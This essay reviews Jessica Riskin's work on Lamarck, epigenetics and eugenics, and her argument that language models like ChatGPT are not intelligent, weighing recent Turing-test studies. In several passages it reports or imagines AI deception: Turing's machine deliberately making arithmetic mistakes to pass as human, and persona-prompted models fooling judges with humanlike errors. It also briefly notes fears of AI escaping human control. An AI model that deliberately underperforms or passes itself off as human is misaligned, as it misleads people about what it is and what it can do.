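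The first is what Lamarck called the power of life, a tendency of living matter to become more complex. He thought that heat or electricity was always producing the simplest organisms out of nonliving matter in water, and that this tendency drove their descendants toward more elaborate forms over a very long time. In an excerpt in *Diving into the mind of pioneering French biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck*, published by the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, Riskin argues that this tendency was not mystical. Physics at the time was full of tendencies, such as gravity, electricity and magnetism, so she sees no reason why living matter shouldn't have one too.

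In the same excerpt, Riskin mentions that Charles Coulomb showed in 1785 that magnetic and electrical forces weaken with the square of the distance, as gravity does. Lamarck's power of life, by contrast, has no size and no rule for when it is stronger or weaker. That is a good reason to be less generous to the idea, which is quite close to aquosity as an explanation of why life became complex.

The second part is responsiveness. The simplest animals merely contract when touched. Insects have a central mass of nerves and can feel. Birds and mammals also have will, and they form new habits when their surroundings create a need. Each time an animal decides to act, fluids flow into the organs it uses, and with many repetitions they strengthen or extend those organs. The offspring inherit these tiny changes. So shorebirds that want food but dislike getting wet stretch their legs, while ducks and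 swans, which like the water, reach down into it and get long necks. The giraffe example, for which he was ridiculed, takes up only one paragraph.

Lamarck also thought that living things had made much of the nonliving world. This idea of his has held up best, though the evidence for it has no bearing on how giraffes inherit their necks. The White Cliffs of Dover are made of shells, and so is the limestone in parts of the Alps and the Rockies. Organisms put the free oxygen into the air, and many of the earth's minerals could not have formed without it. Riskin (2026) reports in *What Lamarck's Giraffe Got Right* that researchers who study how minerals developed now think life is responsible for most mineral species.

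### "Lamarck was right"

Those are the last words of *The Power of Life*. Riskin knows they are provocative, and has explained several times that she means animals help shape the course of evolution by what they do, not that Darwin was wrong. She offers two kinds of evidence, which support quite different conclusions.

One kind is epigenetic inheritance. Epigenetic marks are chemical changes on or around DNA that affect how strongly a cell uses a gene without altering the gene's sequence. An animal can acquire them during its life, and its offspring sometimes inherit them, which does sound like Lamarck. The biologist who hosted Riskin's essay at The Human Evolution Blog said that such findings demolish the Weismann barrier. His most dramatic example was a Spanish study of surrogate pregnancy, in which small RNA molecules from the surrogate's womb entered the embryo and could change how it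 used its genes. But those molecules don't cross the Weismann barrier, because they enter an existing embryo rather than passing from the body into an egg or sperm cell.

The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne argues against this view in *More misguided critique of the modern theory of evolution* (2026), published on Why Evolution Is True. He had not read Riskin's book and said he was criticizing Levine's review of it. He argues that epigenetic marks acquired from the environment vanish within a few generations and do not produce adaptations. After the Dutch famine of 1944–45, the marks were associated with more disease among descendants. Some plants keep such marks for much longer than Coyne allows, but his point about adaptation is more important. For Lamarck's mechanism to work, using an organ has to produce a change that improves that organ in the offspring, and the changes have to add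 up over thousands of generations. Nobody has shown epigenetic marks doing this.

Riskin has persuaded some biologists to look for epigenetic differences in giraffes. The Giraffe Conservation Foundation in Namibia sent cheek swabs from two giraffe species and from okapis, their short-necked relatives, and the team found differences among all three. She calls this very preliminary. Species with different DNA, diets and lives would probably have different epigenetic marks whether or not Lamarck was right. A real test of his idea would need to find a mark that giraffes acquire by stretching, that gets into their eggs or sperm, and that lengthens their calves' necks.

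Her other evidence, about behavior, is much better. On Mindscape she described Yale biologist Martha Muñoz's work on lizards in the Dominican Republic that have spread from sea level up to 3,000 meters. At high elevations the lizards warm up on sunny rocks and have not evolved to tolerate the cold. Sitting on the rocks exposes them to predators, so they hide in crevices, and they have evolved flat heads and short legs that help them fit. Peter and Rosemary Grant, who watched finches in the Galápagos for forty years, found that populations stopped mating with each other long before they became unable to. In both cases the behavior changed first. This is an answer to Scialabba, because biologists can investigate whether behavior or bodies change first.

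However, the lizards' heads became flatter because lizards with flatter heads survived more often and their offspring inherited the genes, not because lizards flattened their heads by squeezing into cracks and passed on the new shape. This is natural selection, but the lizards' behavior determined which traits it favored. Coyne accepts that organisms can influence selection in this way and cites beavers, whose dams create new pressures on them. He says the idea is a standard part of evolutionary theory, that it came from his own teacher Richard Lewontin and others, and that Lamarck had nothing to do with it. Riskin's allies in what they call the extended evolutionary synthesis, including her Stanford colleague Marcus Feldman, think that standard theory gives behavior, development and culture too small a role.

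Recent biology supports a change of emphasis but not Lamarck's mechanism. Carroll, who is sympathetic, introduced Riskin to his listeners in much the same terms. Lamarck was right that behavior matters in evolution, and most of his critics agree, but there is still no good evidence that a giraffe's stretching gives its calves longer necks. David Barash, who reviewed *The Power of Life* for The Wall Street Journal, praised the scholarship and thought Lamarck deserved more credit than he gets. He still concluded, in the extract on Book Marks, that Lamarck belongs "in Darwin's shadow."

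### Eugenics and the ruined globe

Riskin also thinks the passive view of life did harm. According to Penguin Random House's page for *The Power of Life*, denying agency to living beings "has informed two centuries of eugenic policies and environmental destruction." Two centuries is too long for eugenics, a word Francis Galton invented in 1883. Riskin was more careful when she told Carroll that the founders of the modern synthesis, including Julian Huxley, Ronald Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane, were almost all eugenicists, and that this was no accident. If living things are passive material, someone can take charge of them, and Huxley did hope that humans would become the general managers of evolution. At a London conference in 1962, Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, suggested, partly as a joke, that a government could put a sterilizing agent in the food and make people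 apply for a license to have children.

The quotations are appalling, and they show that eugenics was not just a fringe pseudoscience, but they don't show that passive mechanism led to it. Many educated people supported eugenics in the early twentieth century, and most of them had no opinion about Weismann. To establish the link, one would need evidence that biologists who believed in active organisms were less keen on eugenics, and many were not. Eugenicists in France and Latin America were often Lamarckians, who wanted to improve heredity by fighting drink and disease. The belief that habits are hereditary also gave people a reason to concern themselves with how others lived. A reader's comment at Why Evolution Is True says that some Victorians used Lamarck to blame disabled children on their parents' bad habits.

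The book portrays Lamarck favorably. Riskin told the history podcast Drafting the Past that she worried about making a hero of him, so she searched all his papers and writings for any ranking of people by race, sex or class. As far as she can tell, he never made one, even though he spent his life classifying things. She also said in the interview that she takes a stand in the book and doesn't pretend to be neutral. Because her publisher does not use peer review, she asked about fifteen colleagues to read the manuscript, including the Lamarck scholar Pietro Corsi.

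She is less convincing about Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist who claimed that chilling wheat would change its descendants, and whose influence with Stalin wrecked Soviet genetics. Riskin says Lysenko's idea wasn't really Lamarckism, because he imposed the change from outside, as Weismann did with his mice. But Lamarck knew that plants have no habits, and wrote that they change because of differences in heat, light, moisture and nutrition, which is fairly close to what Lysenko claimed.

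In a footnote around 1820, Lamarck described people stripping the land of the plants that protect the soil, drying up springs and driving off animals. He wrote that man seems "destined to exterminate himself after making the globe uninhabitable." Riskin wants conservationists to think of themselves as acting from inside nature, and she calls E. O. Wilson's proposal to leave half the earth to other species crazy, because it treats humans as something one could remove. But people were cutting down forests long before anyone called animals machines. Lamarck's theory that living things remake the world around them also describes the people in his footnote, and it doesn't imply that they should stop.

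## What does she say about artificial intelligence, and does the argument hold?

Riskin's main statement on AI is "A Sort of Buzzing Inside My Head," published in The New York Review of Books in mid-2023. She argues that ChatGPT and other large language models, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, are not intelligent. Her reason is that the founders of AI, in her view, did not believe that intelligence really exists, so their methods could only produce an imitation of it.

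Riskin starts from the game Turing proposed in his 1950 paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence." In this game, now called the Turing Test, a judge exchanges messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and must say which is which. Turing predicted that by the end of the century an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of getting this right after five minutes. Riskin uses that as the pass mark, so a machine passes if it fools judges at least 30 percent of the time. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that the figure was only a prediction. Turing's own standard was whether the judge would be wrong as often as in a version where a man pretends to be a woman.

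### Turing's machine and ChatGPT

Turing's paper includes some imaginary conversations with an intelligent machine. In April 2023 Riskin put the same questions to ChatGPT.

| Question | Turing's imaginary machine, 1950 | ChatGPT, April 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge | Declined, because it "never could write poetry" | Wrote 28 lines, twice the length of a sonnet |
| Add 34,957 to 70,764 | Paused for thirty seconds, then gave 105,621, which is 100 too low | Gave the right answer at once |
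| Choose a move with a king and rook against a lone king | Paused for fifteen seconds, then found checkmate | Announced a checkmate that wasn't even check |
| Would "a spring day" do as well as "a summer's day" in the sonnet's first line? | Objected that it wouldn't scan | Agreed, and wrote another poem |
| Does Mr. Pickwick remind you of Christmas? | "In a way" | "In a way," but added that he had no particular connection with Christmas |

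The chess problem is very easy. The rook only has to move to the enemy king's row, because the machine's own king already covers the squares in front of the enemy king. When Riskin told ChatGPT that its move didn't work, its replies became "increasingly incoherent." ChatGPT was also wrong about Mr. Pickwick, since Christmas is a prominent theme in *The Pickwick Papers*.

Riskin was struck by the manner of the answers. She doesn't put much weight on the wrong ones, because chess programs had existed for decades and she knew that a machine could play. She found an "aura of individual personhood" in Turing's machine, and even felt some affection for it, whereas ChatGPT's answers seemed to her like the phony books on a stage set.

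The comparison is uneven, though. Turing wrote both sides of his conversations, as Riskin acknowledges, and he was funny. His machine was also playing a game in which it had to pass for human, and nobody had told ChatGPT to do that. Later in the paper, Turing explains that a machine playing his game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect sums would give it away. So the modesty Riskin liked may have been part of the machine's attempt to pass for human.

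The ChatGPT column is also out of date. The leading models of late 2026 can find a checkmate in one move and distinguish a question about meter from a request for a new poem. If asked, they will also imitate a diffident Englishman declining to write a sonnet.

One of Riskin's suggestions, to judge a machine by the quality of its mistakes, doesn't depend on which model she used. It draws on Turing's view that intelligent beings could make intelligent mistakes. This is a good idea, and someone could turn it into an experiment. But she then says that a mistake is intelligent only if it reflects thought and interpretation, and that a machine without those capacities can make only technical errors. That is circular, because the mistakes were supposed to show whether the machine has those capacities.

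### The emptiness axiom

Riskin asks why ChatGPT is nothing like the machine Turing imagined, even though it descends from his method. Turing proposed to start with an "unorganised machine," a disordered network of neuron-like parts, and educate it. A "pleasure" signal would make the current arrangement of the parts permanent, and a "pain" signal would disrupt it so that the machine tried others. Engineers today correct a network in small, calculated steps instead of waiting for it to find a good arrangement by chance, but the basic idea is the same.

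Turing also wanted his machine to be fallible and to have initiative. The idea of fallibility came from the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, which implied that a machine for judging mathematical statements would sometimes have no answer unless it was allowed a few mistakes. Turing proposed to give the machine initiative by having it search. Riskin thinks all this might well produce something like a human mind, except that the machine would search only at random or by a fixed rule, never the way a person looks for a good book or the right word.

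In January 1952 Turing defended his approach on the BBC. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite said that a learning machine would need something like appetites, or it wouldn't pay attention to what mattered. Turing replied that it could try things at random and accept corrections. He added that a machine could seem to have free will if it contained a roulette wheel, or if the people watching didn't know how it worked. When the others pressed him to say what thinking was, he could only describe "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head," which gave Riskin her title. His friend Max Newman compared thought to the mosaics of Ravenna, which up close are colored stones and cement.

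Riskin says these remarks assume that no real thinking mind lies beneath intelligent behavior. She calls this assumption the emptiness axiom. The English psychiatrist Ross Ashby, an early figure in cybernetics, put it most bluntly when he said that "real" intelligence was a myth, like the "real" magic a child believes in after seeing conjuring tricks.

Riskin finds the same emptiness among AI's critics. The Berkeley philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that thinking requires a body engaged with the world, and in the 1980s some researchers responded by building robots with sensors. Rodney Brooks of MIT built Herbert, which wandered into people's offices and collected empty soda cans. Herbert had a separate module for each behavior and no overall plan, and Brooks said its apparent intelligence was "in the eye of the observer."

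John Searle, Dreyfus's colleague, imagined himself in a locked room, following English instructions for answering messages in Chinese. People outside would wrongly think that someone in the room understood Chinese. Riskin agrees that passing the test therefore doesn't guarantee understanding, but she thinks Searle reached the same position as the others. He wanted scientists to say that tiny eye movements keep a driver's view stable, not that the driver makes them in order to keep it stable. She compares this to T. H. Huxley's view that consciousness is like a locomotive's whistle, which doesn't help to pull the train.

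This is unfair to Searle. He insisted throughout his career that consciousness is real and affects what people do. The eye movements are a reflex, and he used them to argue against attributing unconscious purposes to the brain.

Riskin's argument comes down to four steps:

1. The founders of AI held that intelligence is an appearance in the eye of the observer.
2. They designed their methods to produce that appearance.
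3. Language models descend from those methods.
4. So a language model presents the appearance of a person and contains no person.

### Did the founders deny that minds exist?

No critic seems to have published a reply to the essay, so objections have to come from work on other subjects or from the argument itself.

The first step is half right. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) quotes the 1955 proposal that gave the field its name, and it doesn't fit Riskin's description very well. The four researchers who wrote it conjectured that people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bender thinks they had no basis for this, but they presumably believed that intelligence has features, since they hoped to describe them.

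A different phrase from the same proposal supports Riskin, because it defines intelligence by what an observer would call intelligent. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, quotes the proposal's definition of the AI problem as getting machines to do things that people would call intelligent "if a human were so behaving."

Gonçalves also quotes two remarks by Turing that don't fit her argument. In 1948 Turing wrote that whether people regard something as intelligent is determined "as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the properties of the thing, which still gives the properties a large role. In 1951 he said that arranging a machine's education so that it automatically grew into a form its makers had planned would be a "gross form of cheating." If he had cared only about appearances, he would have had no reason to object to a rigged machine that performed well.

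Explaining something is also different from denying that it exists. Physicists explain heat as the motion of molecules without denying that heat is real. Newman was right that a mosaic is made of stones, but the mosaics in Ravenna are still pictures. Ashby does seem to have denied that there was anything to explain. Turing's remarks are compatible with the view that intelligence is real and made of simpler operations, but Riskin tends to treat that view as if it were Ashby's.

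Riskin has a good explanation of why denial might have appealed to the founders of AI. In a 2020 essay for The New York Review of Books, on the historian Henry Cowles's book *The Scientific Method*, she argued that "the scientific method" was a feat of branding. Magazine editors, educators and management experts made the phrase famous in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when the sciences were splitting from the humanities and needed something to set them apart. The psychologist B. F. Skinner developed his ideas partly in the magazines that promoted it. In the Turing essay, Riskin describes how he removed "mind" and "will" from psychology. A founder who wanted to look scientific had good reason to avoid those words too.

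She also connects the emptiness axiom to intelligence testing and eugenics. Testers reduced intelligence to a single measurable quantity, and eugenicists later attributed it to DNA. In her account, people used these reductive models to justify unequal schooling and tens of thousands of forced sterilizations, and AI's founders took the same approach to its logical extreme. She doesn't accuse Turing of bad intentions; he was himself sentenced to hormone treatment in Britain in 1952 for being gay.

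But the testers and Ashby disagreed about whether intelligence is real. Anyone who ranks people by intelligence has to think it is, and so does a government that sterilizes people for lacking it. Riskin also gives too little credit to the humane side of Turing's standard. Turing wrote that people usually follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks," and she correctly replies that they often haven't. Yet people who refused to credit others with full intelligence could always say that something was missing inside, however well those others talked and wrote. A standard based on behavior makes that excuse harder to use.

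### Do the builders' beliefs settle what they built?

Even if all the founders agreed with Ashby, it wouldn't follow that their machines are mindless. A charitable version of Riskin's argument is that engineers seldom get something they weren't trying to make. But training often produces abilities that nobody planned in detail. Gonçalves notes, for example, that language models can learn to add numbers without anyone teaching them directly.

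Riskin's earlier work makes this step especially awkward for her. The argument from design also assumed that a machine contains only what its maker put there. The thinkers she admires in *The Restless Clock* rejected that assumption, and since she takes their side, she can't easily say that a machine has no mind because nobody meant to give it one.

Riskin doesn't discuss in the essay whether a neural network could be a case of active mechanism, a material thing that makes itself. A network begins as a mass of random numbers and becomes organized through experience. But a training program outside the network defines what counts as an error and changes the numbers accordingly, which resembles the passive picture of evolution she dislikes. Lamarck's shorebirds changed because they wanted things, and a language model has no obvious wants, so Braithwaite's point about appetites still has some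 force.

The answer is less clear for systems that learn by acting, such as those that practice on programming tasks and are rewarded for solving them. Their actions determine what they learn from, somewhat as the Dominican lizards' behavior influenced their evolution. By Riskin's criteria, whether a machine is active or passive depends on how it learns, not on Ashby's opinion of intelligence.

### The five-minute test

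In 2023 Riskin suspected that most people who said chatbots had passed the Turing Test hadn't given them the authentic version, which has a hidden person as well as a hidden machine. She was probably right. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. Players who got a bot recognized it only 60 percent of the time, but each had a single partner, so they couldn't compare the bot with a person.

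Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the version of the test she had asked for. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then picked the one they thought was human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to play a humanlike character. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56 percent of the time with the same instructions.

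The instructions mattered a lot. They described an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang, according to *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026). Without them, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 percent. That is still above Riskin's bar of 30 percent, but the bar isn't very high, since ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, got 23 percent. A fairer bar is 50 percent, the score expected if judges guessed at random, and GPT-4.5 exceeded that only when it was told to play the character.

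Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got a very different result. With no time limit, only one participant mistook the language model for the human. Participants took more than five minutes to decide, and Temtsin suggests that short time limits may explain why models did well in other studies. Jones and Bergen later gave judges fifteen minutes, and they still took GPT-5 for human 59 percent of the time and LLaMa-3.1 56 percent, while ELIZA's rate dropped to 17 percent. The extra time helped judges identify ELIZA but not the newer systems. Temtsin's result probably reflects the model and how it was set up more than what language models can do.

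The way the models won complicates Riskin's comparison with Turing's dialogues. Judges tended to pick a partner who made small typos, didn't know about some topic, or answered informally. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models were winning because they made mistakes like a human would. Turing's machine had charmed Riskin partly by getting its sum wrong and admitting that it couldn't write poetry.

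Riskin might answer that passing as some young person online is very different from being a particular person. Wellyanto and colleagues made a first attempt at the harder test of imitating a particular person. They built a system to imitate one of themselves, using ten years of that author's messages, and asked friends and colleagues to pick out the real author. When the author's friends also did impressions, the judges chose the system over them in 7 of 10 rounds. Against the real author, the system fooled the judges in 7 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance, but they suggest that language models needn't always have a generic tone.

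So her description of how chatbots talk is out of date for later systems, and her question about the five-minute test has been answered. She didn't intend her main conclusion to depend on either. She wrote that the systems are not intelligent "whether or not" they pass, which is one of the positions that Rapaport (2026) tries to sort out in *Has AI Succeeded?*. Jones and Bergen don't claim that passing proves intelligence or consciousness either, and Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

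### Is there an "I" in ChatGPT?

One of Riskin's undergraduates wondered whether he, like ChatGPT, just took patterns from his experience and repeated them in a slightly different form. "No!" she told him, saying that he was in there doing the thinking, but "There's no 'I' in ChatGPT." The student didn't seem sure, and he and the others asked how anyone could tell.

Riskin deserves credit for telling this story, because the students had found the weakest point in her case. She concedes that it would be mere dogma to say that ChatGPT can't be intelligent because it's a computer. She doesn't think a test could settle the matter. She writes that people recognize another intelligent being through "sympathetic identification" and "a latching of minds."

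But people feel this toward chatbots too. One of Jones and Bergen's judges sensed a "genuine real person" in GPT-4.5. Either such feelings are evidence, in which case some of it now favors the machines, or they can be badly wrong and people need another way to check them. She has ruled out tests. She could say that five minutes is too short for minds to latch, and that a long acquaintance would expose the emptiness. That may be so, but it is a prediction that somebody could test.

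The best reason for caution comes from the mesmerism tests described in Riskin's first book. The blindfolded boy really did faint, but at a tree that had not been magnetized. A strong feeling that another person is present may be equally poor evidence that someone is there.

None of this shows that ChatGPT or any later model has an "I." Even when a system performs as well as a person, its performance may not reveal what, if anything, it is like inside. Riskin took a similar view of free will in her February 2025 review of Robert Sapolsky's *Determined*. She wrote that science can't prove there is no free will, because the question is philosophical, and that treating it as scientific extends science beyond its bounds. Whether a language model has an inner self looks like the same sort of question. If it is, neither better test scores nor a history of what Turing and Ashby believed will answer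 it.

### Charybdis and the warnings about risk

Riskin wrote the essay during a wave of public warnings about AI. In March 2023, thousands of people, including Elon Musk and many computer scientists, signed an open letter calling for a pause in development. In May, the Center for AI Safety released a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Riskin reports these warnings and lists the main fears: floods of disinformation, catastrophic failures in power grids or weapons systems, and machines that escape human control. She calls Musk's talk of "summoning the demon" sensationalist, but she doesn't say how likely she thinks any of the dangers are.

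Riskin objects to comparing the new AI systems to Frankenstein's monster. The monster was monstrous because he had a mind and feelings, which she thinks the systems lack. She suggests comparing them instead to Charybdis, the whirlpool that nearly destroyed Odysseus, "eternally sucking the world in and belching it out."

Riskin's comparison to Charybdis allows that a machine without a self can be dangerous, since Charybdis could drown people. The image suits systems that swallow the world's writing and return a blander version of it. It's less helpful for fears about control, because a whirlpool stays in one place and sailors who know about it can avoid it. One of the dangers Riskin lists is a system that pursues its goals in ways nobody foresaw, which could happen whether or not the system has an inner life.

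She doesn't seem to have developed these remarks since. In her 2026 interview on Mindscape, AI came up mainly when Carroll joked that her dog's barking showed listeners she wasn't an AI. She has apparently taken no public position on how governments should regulate AI, or on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.
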